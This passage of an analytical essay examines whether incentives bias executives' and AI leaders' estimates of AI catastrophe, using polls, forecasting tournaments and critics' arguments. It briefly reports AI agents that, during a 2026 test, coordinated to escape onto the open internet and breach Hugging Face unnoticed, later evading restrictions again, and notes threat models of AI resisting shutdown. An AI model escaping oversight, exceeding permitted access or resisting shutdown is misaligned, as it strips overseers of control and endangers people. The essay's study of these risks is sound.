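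Managers relied heavily on the safe return of earlier flights. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on some of those flights. In one case the damage was a third as deep as it took to make a seal fail in an experiment, which officials called a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

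A frontier developer could make the same mistake by treating every release that doesn't end in catastrophe as proof of safety. If each release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a developer would still have about a 90% chance of making ten releases without one.

Risk estimates can also shrink as they pass up through management. If each of six layers of management reports a third of the risk reported to it, an engineer's estimate of 1 in 100 reaches the top as about 1 in 73,000. The executive then sincerely believes that the system is safe because managers at every layer were a little too reassuring.

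Feynman suggested that NASA's managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep the government's money coming, or might have believed their own figure, in which case they were hardly communicating with their engineers. Only the second explanation involves a change in belief, and Feynman didn't show that incentives caused one. He also interviewed people after the explosion, when engineers had good reason to remember their doubts.

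Bad news about AI has to pass through even more people to reach executives at companies that use AI but don't develop it. A researcher's worry has to get through the developer's management and then its sales staff before it reaches the head of a supermarket chain, and sales staff have no reason to bring up extinction. Leaders of frontier developers are much closer to the research, so if they underestimate the danger, they probably do so despite having been warned.

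### Leaders who say the danger is real

Leaders of frontier AI developers would lose more than almost anyone else from slowing down, so they have the strongest incentive to believe that AI is safe. Yet some of them, and some of their staff, have said alarming things about AI, which suggests that people don't simply believe whatever pays them best.

The two figures for Amodei are second-hand, one from ITnews' *CEO Anthropic оцінив ймовірність катастрофи від ШІ у 25%* (2026) and the other from Népszava's *„A harmadik verzió, hogy az AI teljesen függetlenül elkezdi irtani az emberiséget”*. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes his later interview with CNN. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported posts on X by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company.

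| Who | When | Outcome | Time window | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Reported in March 2026 | A catastrophic or even existential outcome | None given | 25% |
| Amodei | Reported later in 2026 | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given | 10–25% |
| Amodei | September 2026 | Runaway AI agents do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | 6 to 12 months | "Could" |
| Amodei, on CNN | September 2026 | "Things will go wrong" | None given | "Not all that high" |
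| Altman | September 2026 | AI escapes human control | None given | Possible |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | The next decade | Over 10% |
| Coxon | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | "Could" |

Musk and Hassabis gave no probability or date when they endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. In these statements, Amodei was the only one of the four leaders to put a number on the danger, and his numbers cover catastrophes that humanity might survive. A 25% chance of catastrophe is compatible with any chance of extinction from zero to 25%.

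Hubinger's statement is the most precise of the alarming ones. It implies a hazard rate of at least 1% a year, about seven times the rate implied by the executive's estimate of a 10% risk over 75 years. He was giving his own view rather than Anthropic's and later added that the risk from today's models is low, according to the Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability of his own.

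These statements don't fit well with the simplest version of the theory, in which a big enough incentive makes people think a danger is small. But they don't show that incentives had no effect. An executive who would have put the risk of catastrophe at 40% as a university professor might put it at 20% as the head of an AI company and still sound alarmed.

Motivated reasoning could also affect whether a leader believes that AI would be more dangerous without her. If she believes this, she can justify building AI even if she thinks it might kill everyone. Amodei wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that Anthropic had tried to make companies compete on safety. He had a personal reason to care about the benefits, because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Coxon described the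 same reasoning more critically, saying that people at Anthropic think nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

Suppose an executive thinks the chance of extinction is 20% if her company drops out of the AI race and 15% if it stays in. She then has a strong reason to stay. But if the true figures are 20% and 21%, staying increases the risk. She could be quite accurate about the overall danger and still be wrong about the comparison that justifies her job. That comparison is also harder to check than either figure, because nobody can observe both what happens with her company in the race and what would have happened without it.

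### Are the warnings publicity?

Some critics think the leaders don't mean what they say. Alberto listed "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of Amodei's September essay, and Quartz thought an earlier essay of his read partly as "a positioning statement". Sonnenfeld and his co-authors noted in 2023 that talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful. It can also make the company sound responsible. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out the tension between warning about a technology and asking investors to pay for more of it.

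Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and then "express fear privately". This suggests that the warnings are not mainly advertising, since advertising should be stronger in public than in private. However, he is only one witness, and he wanted people to take the danger seriously. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that Amodei himself accused the industry of having lied about AI's risks for too long, although making that accusation also helps his own company look good.

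The call to slow down may not have been good for business. Business Today (2026) reported that it worried investors, many of whom sold shares and pushed prices down. Amodei was also working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so a desire to publicize the company can't explain where his concern came from, though it might explain how often and when he talks about those risks.

Some people also suspect that developers want rules that would hurt their competitors. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for a $20 million audit each year. That would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. A market leader could therefore support strict rules out of self-interest. Amodei acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, or bending regulation to its own advantage.

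This is a plausible motive for supporting particular laws, but it doesn't explain Hubinger's post well. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI smarter than any human) and wasn't clearly on track to get one, so a regulator who believed him would scrutinize Anthropic first.

Competition may favour leaders who think the risk is low, but AI also attracts people who think it will be enormously powerful, and many of them were worried before they had any shares to protect. An expert told Népszava that Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic because he thought AI needed a safer approach. He presumably hired people who agreed. Coxon, who worked at both companies, said people at Anthropic understood the stakes, while many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" them.

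Selection and sincere belief together probably explain most of the alarm among Anthropic's staff. Hinton's estimate supports this, because he has had no AI company to promote since leaving Google and his figure is about the same as Hubinger's. According to NDTV, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable.

Other critics think Amodei is too calm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism", which he described as quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi replied that Amodei was caricaturing people more worried than he was, and that his real message was to take the danger seriously but not call for anything too burdensome. If thezvi is right, Amodei's incentives may have affected his view of what to do more than his view of the danger.

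### How to detect a motivated belief

A pollster can't tell from one answer whether incentives have shaped an executive's belief. LeCun, when he was at Meta, thought the danger was ridiculous, while Hubinger puts the risk above 10%. Both were senior scientists at frontier developers and had broadly similar reasons to hope that AI is safe. At least one of them is badly wrong, but knowing their incentives isn't enough to tell which, and someone who believes something because it suits them can still be right.

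Repeated estimates from the same people would be more informative. If incentives make people believe the risk is lower, their estimates should fall after they join a developer or receive shares in it, and rise after they leave and sell. Amodei's statements look a little like the predicted fall, since he went from 25% to "not all that high" as Anthropic was preparing its IPO. But the two statements may refer to different outcomes, and he might consider 10% "not all that high". He told CNN that he used to give single probabilities because they were easy to express, and now preferred to talk about which choices lead to good or bad outcomes. A fair comparison would need estimates for the same outcome and time window at both dates.

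The IQ experiments suggest a second test, which is whether people respond evenly to good and bad news. Suppose an executive puts the risk at 5%, and then something happens that is twice as likely if AI is heading for disaster as if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to about 9.5%. Equally strong good news should instead lower it from 5% to about 2.6%. If she lowers it that far after good news but raises it only to 6% after bad news, she is probably protecting a belief she likes. Executives who honestly disagree about the risk would start from different estimates but respond evenly to both kinds of news. They might also disagree about how much an event such as the attack on Hugging Face proves, so the pollster should ask them in advance what they would conclude from such an event.

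Researchers can't assign chief executives to companies at random, but they could adapt Mayraz's experiment. They could promise a randomly chosen half of a group of forecasters a bonus that grows with AI companies' share prices, then pay everyone for accurate predictions about AI accidents over the next year. If the forecasters with the bonus expected fewer accidents, the bonus would be the reason. Because the bonus would be only a few hundred dollars and the accidents small, the experiment would not measure how a fortune affects beliefs about extinction.

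A person can also protect a belief by avoiding information that might contradict it. Some participants in the IQ experiments paid to avoid learning their exact score. By this standard, Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees counts against motivated belief, because evaluators may find things the company would rather not know. But CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had not shared its latest model with security bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested OpenAI's newest model before its release. Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as legal restrictions or the risk of theft.

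Among companies that use AI, a pollster could compare executives who profit from it with executives whose businesses it threatens, such as the head of a cloud-computing reseller and the head of a translation agency. If incentives shape beliefs about extinction, the reseller's head should give the lower estimate of the risk. But the agency's head may also expect AI to improve faster because she has lost customers to it, so the pollster would have to ask both when they expect powerful AI to arrive.

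## The case that low estimates are correct

Even if tests like these showed that executives believe AI is safe because they profit from it, it wouldn't follow that AI is more dangerous than they think. Some forecasters with no AI company to protect have also given very low estimates.

### The debunking argument

A *debunking argument* is an argument that a belief deserves little trust because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Applied to executives, it runs:

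1. Executives gain from a low estimate of the risk.
2. A belief caused by gain does not track the evidence.
3. So executives' low estimates carry no weight.

The argument also requires that executives' gain from a low estimate caused them to make it. A shipowner who profits from believing the weather will stay calm may still have based that belief on a barometer reading.

Even with that premise, the argument only removes a reason to trust the executives, whose low estimates may well be correct. Suppose an investor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and then hears a chief executive call AI safe. If the executive would have said so whether or not it was true, the investor should stay at 10%. If the executive would have said it 95% of the time in a safe world and 80% of the time in a dangerous one, she should lower her estimate to about 8.6%, and neither case gives her a reason to raise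 it.

The first premise is weak for user companies, whose leaders gain little besides peace of mind from a false belief about extinction. Leaders of frontier developers have much more to gain, but several of them say they are worried.

People can also gain from raising alarm about AI. A safety researcher may depend on grants, an author may have a book about doom to sell, and a developer may want its product to sound powerful. Anyone who dismisses executives' low estimates because they have something to gain would have to dismiss these people's warnings for the same reason. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, said in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that what people want shapes what they predict, and that some of the alarm may be marketing. But she also suspected that technology executives overestimate how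 well their fortunes and bunkers would protect them.

There is some evidence of bias among the people most worried about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, studied a forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months and barely changed one another's minds. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where events would soon have exposed a mistake. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when they were unlikely to be proved wrong.

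### Forecasters without an AI company to protect

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on various dangers. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Nobody could check forecasts for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Hadshar and the institute wrote up the results on AI.

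For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe if progress up to 2030 is slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

In both years, "catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. "Extinction", which only the 2022 figures cover, meant fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The table gives median answers.

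| Who and when | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | Catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | Catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% |

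These figures support the view of many of the 58% in Yale's poll. Less than eight months before the poll, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million. An executive who wasn't worried about the next five years agreed with people with excellent forecasting records. But neither the superforecasters' median nor the AI experts' was zero, and the experts' figure for 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'.

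The superforecasters gave low estimates partly because they thought powerful AI was far away. In a follow-up survey, their median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. These medians imply that they saw at most about a 23% chance of AGI by 2070. By 2026, superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047. An executive who relied on the 2022 forecasts should therefore raise her estimate, but not by much. Even if the superforecasters had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median would have been only 1%, so most of them must have thought that humanity would survive it.

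Their record on AI since then is poor. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could check by 2025. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%.

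The more accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics, which is a reason to doubt their predicted dates but weaker evidence against their view that killing nearly everyone would be very hard.

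Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's overall estimates in 2026, which did not assume slow or rapid progress, were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The 2050 estimate is lower than the 5% that experts gave in the tournament, even though AI had improved faster than most of them expected. The difference may only reflect who answered. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

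These 2026 figures are for catastrophes that most of humanity would survive. In 2022 the AI experts thought extinction by 2050 was about 22% as likely as a catastrophe. If that ratio still holds, a 2% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a little under a 0.5% chance of extinction by 2050. This is a rough guess, and the earlier experiments on wording showed that a different question could have produced quite different numbers.

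The row an executive can cite depends on what she expects from AI. The head of a user company who expects slow progress can cite the top row's 0.08% by 2030. The head of a frontier developer who tells investors that AGI is three years away has to use the bottom row, where the risk is 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. Even the slow scenario may assume faster progress than some people expect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that this scenario already describes something close to AGI by 2030. Anyone who expects less than that might reasonably put the risk below 0.08%.

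The forecasters considered smaller harms much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031.

The institute has also started collecting such forecasts from AI models. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that these forecasts put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The models have no financial stake in the answer, but the companies that trained them do, so the forecasts are not clearly independent evidence.

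### What low forecasts take for granted

Forecasts can also be low because forecasters expect governments to step in. A reader replying to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, pointed out that low forecasts therefore don't show that regulation is unnecessary. If a forecast is low because of expected regulation, dropping the regulation would raise it. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some members thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could happen.

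The forecasters still thought the problem was important despite their low estimates. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers facing humanity, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They may have thought AI was the more neglected danger.

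### One in five, within five years

Some experts have given estimates that sound far higher. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) cited the MIT AI Risk Initiative's survey of 272 experts, reporting a one in five chance that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions within five years. NDTV reported a single figure from the same survey, a 10% chance of catastrophic harm.

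In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts estimated each of 24 risks separately for the period from late 2025 to late 2030 and gave no overall figure. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons. But the study also counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so the 21.5% includes outcomes in which nobody dies.

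The financial threshold of $100 billion is easy to reach. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would pass it, although AI did not cause all of those losses. The tournament's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The MIT team pointed to this difference in definitions when it compared its estimates with the tournament's 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

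The 21.5% also assumes that companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, it falls to 12%.

Combining the 24 risks would also be a mistake. Eighteen of them had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent. The team warned against this reasoning because it had not asked the experts for a combined probability and because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

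An executive can accept all of these estimates and still think extinction by 2030 is extremely unlikely. But that belief doesn't justify ignoring catastrophic risk in general, because any board would want to discuss a one in five chance of a disaster that could cost $100 billion.

### LeCun on machines and motives

In June 2023 LeCun said that fear of an AI takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines". People compete for power because they evolved to, and in his view there is no good reason to expect software to do the same. Some teams in the tournament agreed that AI would have no ill intent.

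However, a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because an AI with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody shuts it down. Other teams thought that an advanced system might act preemptively to prevent a shutdown. People disagree about whether AI will pursue goals so single-mindedly.

LeCun's off switch works only if someone notices that something is wrong and the AI is still running on machines its developer controls. His remark that people who realise a system isn't safe "just don't build it" is true of a single careful developer, but in a race, one company that misjudges the danger is enough for an unsafe system to be built.

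LeCun's comparison with the turbojet is better. Engineers made jet engines extremely reliable without solving every problem before the first flight, and AI developers may be able to do the same. But engineers learned from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. LeCun is probably right that people will learn to make AI safe if its early failures are also small, but the comparison fails if the first serious failure could kill everyone. Perhaps the most important disagreement between LeCun and people like Hinton is over how severe those early failures could be.

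### Narayanan and Kapoor on normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. Companies have to turn a new method into products and then reorganise their work around them, and they move slowest where mistakes could kill people. A system would have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone put it in charge of a power grid, so people would have time to find its faults.

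Slow adoption would protect power grids and hospitals, but it would help less against an accident inside a frontier developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test, not working for a customer. A developer that uses its own models to build better ones also doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt them. And a system that behaves well on minor tasks may behave differently when it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that controlling a developer's computers is still far from controlling the world, and that an AI would have to overcome many people and institutions to do so.

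Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting any probability on extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask whether anyone would believe them if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. They argue that people would demand evidence, and should demand it of AI forecasters too. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, so he doesn't oppose all forecasting. He and Kapoor object to extinction forecasts because no validated model produces them, and because a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a guess that reasonable people can reject.

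This objection applies as much to 0.38% as to 10%. If nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, an executive can't claim to know that it is tiny. Governments also have to act on uncertain judgements about other unprecedented dangers, and waiting for a validated model of extinction has its own risks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evidence of such a danger might come too late, but they want policymakers to ask for the argument behind a number before relying on it.

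### Huang on openness and rivals

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips developers use to train their models. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, he argued that the way to make AI safe is to develop it in the open, rather than in secret by a company that asks others to trust it. This is a good argument against leaving safety to a few developers, because outsiders can find faults that a company has missed or would rather not report. But a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back if someone later finds a dangerous use for it.

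Huang was on stage in Los Angeles on September 14, 2026, when President Trump phoned him, and he put the call on speakerphone. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said critics were playing into the hands of people who didn't want AI to succeed, possibly including China. Financial Express (2026) described Huang as agreeing with the president.

If AI warnings help China, that may be a reason to be careful about slowing down, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true. Trump claimed that AI "will not be taking over" but gave no argument about how AI works. Huang profits from selling chips, which is a reason not to rely on his word, but it doesn't make his argument for openness any better or worse.

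### After the attack on Hugging Face

The MIT experts answered in late 2025 and the institute's panel in May and June 2026, both before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, hundreds of agents coordinated to reach the open internet during a test, and the researchers running it didn't know this was happening. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

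These events weaken several reasons for calm. An off switch is little use to people who don't know they need it. It is also harder to argue that AI agents will stay where their developers put them, or that coordination between hundreds of them is far-fetched. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

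Losing control of some agents is still far from extinction. To kill everyone, an AI would have to keep running after people noticed it, defeat their attempts to stop it, obtain a means of killing on an enormous scale, and then reach people in remote places. One team in the tournament noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and others doubted that an AI would have any reason to hunt them down. The more worried forecasters replied that an AI might design new pathogens or improve itself until it found a method, and that it would need to succeed only once.

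How far the incidents should raise an estimate depends on why it was low. Take two executives who split the chance of extinction into two factors:

| | Chance of losing control of powerful AI | Chance of extinction if that happens | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First executive, before July | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| First executive, after July | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Second executive, before July | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
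| Second executive, after July | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |

The first executive had relied on developers to keep AI under control, so her estimate rises fivefold. The second had always expected accidents but thought humanity would survive them, and he has learned little about whether it would. He might still become more worried about catastrophes short of extinction, such as a long failure of the banking system.

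The incidents also partly support the optimists. The attack killed nobody, and OpenAI paused some of its training in response, which is how people should respond to a warning if LeCun's comparison with the turbojet is right. But agents got around restrictions again in September, so the first round of fixes was evidently not enough.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a later survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They could hold that view without thinking extinction is likely, because someone who puts the chance at 1% might still consider that risk far too high.

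### Leaving it to governments and specialists

The head of a company that uses AI has another defence, which doesn't depend on the size of the risk. She has no say in how OpenAI trains its models and knows little about the subject, so she may reasonably leave the matter to governments and specialists, who have both influence and knowledge, and concentrate on running her company. She already leaves nuclear strategy to other people for the same reasons.

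The MIT experts largely agreed with this division of labour. They gave governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI the highest responsibility for nearly every risk, usually 4 or 5 out of 5. The research team added that companies further down the supply chain would generally act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. But the experts also assigned moderate to high responsibility to *deployers*, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines as organisations that put AI into products or services, including for their own internal use. Most big user companies are deployers, so a bank that lets AI agents move money, for example, can't leave the safety of those agents to the government.

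The defence also assumes that someone else is managing the risk. A chief executive who relies on the federal government to do this should at least check whether it is trying to. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and Vice President JD Vance said he felt a "bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them.

Her influence is small but not zero. As a customer, she might spend $100 million a year with a developer that takes in $50 billion, or 0.2% of its revenue. If she moves to a rival, the industry as a whole loses nothing. A hundred such customers would account for 20%, and a developer would probably listen if they all asked for independent safety tests. They would need legal advice first, since an organised boycott could raise antitrust problems.

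As an investor, she can usually do less. A company with 0.1% of a developer's shares can ask questions at the annual meeting but can't win a vote, especially when a founder controls most of the votes. A company with a large stake or a board seat can't justify inaction by saying it lacks influence.

She probably has the most influence as a lobbyist, because politicians listen to large employers. Suppose a law would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and her public support would raise its chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. Her support would then reduce the risk by one in a million, equivalent to saving 8,000 of the eight billion people alive, which seems worth a few afternoons of her time.

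But calculations like this can justify almost anything, because a tiny chance of saving everyone outweighs nearly every ordinary goal. They also depend on her being able to recognise a good law. Most of the expected benefit disappears if she is almost as likely to support a harmful law, such as one that protects a careless developer from competition, so her lack of expertise is a better excuse than her lack of power.

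She can also do something about this excuse. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the MIT study and reviewed its design, but did not influence how the researchers collected or interpreted the data. A company can pay people to find out how dangerous a frontier model is without knowing how to train one or having any influence over one.

An executive who leaves the question to specialists must also accept their answer. She could say that she has no opinion of her own, or that the chance of extinction in the next few years is probably very small. She couldn't say "never", because neither the superforecasters nor the experts did.

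## What executives said in 2026, in public and in private

Sonnenfeld asked executives about the danger of AI again at a closed meeting in Washington in the week of September 14, 2026, three years after most of his online audience had said "never". Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) reported that President Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax in his phone call to Huang that Monday. In Yale's poll, 93% of the executives said Trump was wrong.

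The figures come from a Wall Street Journal report, as relayed by the Indonesian news site jabarpos.id. Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, the following week, and 88% of the executives thought he should raise cooperation on AI safety guidelines. About three-quarters expected that he wouldn't push for shared limits. So at least roughly 63% (88 + 75 − 100) thought he should raise the subject but expected him not to push for limits.

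Many of the guests came from outside Silicon Valley, including the heads of the toolmaker Snap-on, the glassmaker Corning, and Motorola Solutions. Like the 2023 poll, this one seems to have covered mostly companies that use AI rather than develop it.

### Why 93% isn't a rise from 42%

In 2023, 42% of Yale's respondents said that AI could destroy humanity within five or ten years. The 93% who rejected Trump's word "hoax" in 2026 were answering a broader question, so the two figures don't show that the share of worried executives more than doubled. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand would say that Trump was wrong. So would one who expects a catastrophe in 2060, since the published account mentions no time window. Respondents could also disagree with Trump without believing that AI might cause extinction. Someone who fears that AI will cripple power grids but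 thinks it could never kill everyone could have been in the other 58% in 2023 and the 93% in 2026.

The second question from 2023 makes a fairer comparison. On Egan's account, 58% of the executives said then that the potential catastrophe was not overstated. Presumably all of them would have rejected "hoax", and many of the other 42% might have too, because a danger can be both real and overstated. If Sonnenfeld had used Trump's wording in 2023, anywhere from 58% to 100% might have rejected it. The share who reject "hoax" could therefore have risen by as much as 35 points, or not at all. On Chief Executive's account, only 42% thought AI could have catastrophic implications, so the largest possible rise is 51 points.

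jabarpos.id reported that dozens of executives attended the Washington meeting but gave no exact number. Axios reported that 70 executives answered Yale's questions at the same kind of meeting a year earlier. If 70 answered again, about 65 disagreed with Trump and five did not.

Some executives may have been judging Trump rather than AI. *Behind closed doors, our top CEOs say Trump is bad for business* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) described the previous year's guests as "primarily Republicans", so simple partisanship is an unlikely explanation if the 2026 audience was similar. But most of the 2025 guests had said anonymously that Trump's tariffs hurt them, so they were used to disagreeing with him. The word "hoax" also implies that somebody invented the danger, and an executive can think that Hinton is mistaken without thinking that he is lying.

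There is still some reason to think opinion had moved. Sonnenfeld has polled audiences like this for years, and the result surprised him. The executives also pressed for more discussion of how to prevent harm from AI, in the formal sessions and afterwards. But he would have to ask the 2023 question again to find out how many had changed their minds about extinction.

### Two subjects called "AI risk"

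Chief executives had also seemed alarmed about AI in February. Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026) reported on a survey of 142 of them by the Conference Board and the Business Council, an association of chief executives. In the survey, 60% named AI or new technology as a top risk, up from 53% in the previous quarter. AI ranked first among the risks for the first time since the Conference Board began asking about it in 2024.

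The executives, however, were answering a question about "top business risks impacting their industries", according to The Conference Board's *US CEO Confidence*. CIO Dive (2026) explained that a company that invests too little in AI may fall behind its rivals, while one that invests too much may earn a poor return and anger its investors. Axios added that a viral post about AI could cause a company's shares to fall sharply, and that even the shares of Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, had fallen 15% since the start of the year. These are serious problems for a chief executive, but they don't threaten people's lives.

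The survey's other answers fit this reading. The Conference Board's index of executives' confidence rose from 48 to 59, the highest in a year, and the share planning to increase capital spending rose from 22% to 35%. Executives who had just realised that AI might kill everyone would probably not have become so much more confident about the economy.

The two kinds of risk also call for opposite responses. A chief executive who fears falling behind will buy more AI sooner, while one who fears a catastrophe will want frontier developers to slow down.

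Suppose a survey asks executives to name the top risks to their industry. The head of a retailer sees a 30% chance that a rival with better AI will take a large part of her sales within three years, and a 0.01% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. She will name AI. The head of a ferry company sees no commercial threat from AI but puts the chance of extinction at 10%. He will name fuel prices instead. Based on their answers, she would be counted as more worried about AI, even though he thinks extinction is far more likely.

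Other surveys of 2026 have the same limitation:

- In January, 38% of American chief executives told The Conference Board that AI would have a negative impact on their own companies that year.
- In October, the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder (2026) reported that 48% of 843 chief executives considered the adoption and impact of AI an extremely critical challenge, up from 37% in 2025. Half named AI investment as one of the three most important changes they were making.
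- Also in October, KPMG published a survey of 1,400 chief executives, which People Matters' *31% flag cyber risks, 28% cite economic uncertainty* (2026) described. The most common threat to growth was cybersecurity, at 31%. Ethical concerns such as privacy and bias were the leading obstacle to using AI, but 79% called AI a top investment priority, up from 71%.

An executive could give the gloomiest answer to every one of these questions and still believe that AI could never destroy humanity.

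### Anonymous and named answers

Many executives at the Washington meeting were reluctant to talk about the danger under their own names because they feared being at odds with the Trump administration, according to jabarpos.id. The anonymous poll let them express their concern as a group. Chris Layden, who runs the staffing company Kelly, was one of the few to speak openly. He said the potential dangers of AI and the risk of losing to China both needed serious attention, and he asked government and business to think harder about jobs. Layden thus acknowledged the danger without challenging Trump's main argument, which is about China.

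In April 2026 Semafor, a news company, brought 500 chief executives to Washington. Its editor wrote in *A resilient economy, despite it all* (Smith, 2026) that he had never felt such a gap there between what people said on the record and in private. He thought executives kept quiet because they valued being able to call Trump's aides and have their problems fixed. Their private complaints were about the administration. On AI, he found that optimism had replaced "something closer to panic". Executives may therefore speak differently in public and in private without hiding a fear of AI catastrophe.

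What executives say in public about AI risk can reflect who is president as well as what they believe. Trump dismisses the danger from AI, so executives who depend on his goodwill have a reason to play it down. If a later president wanted companies to support strict AI laws, the same executives would have a reason to exaggerate their fear.

Anonymity removes the fear of punishment, but it doesn't stop people from using a poll to send a message. If Sonnenfeld kept to the previous year's practice, the meeting followed the Chatham House rule, so guests could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. They also knew that he publicises his results. An executive with only mild worries about AI might have voted against "hoax" to put pressure on Trump before he met Xi.

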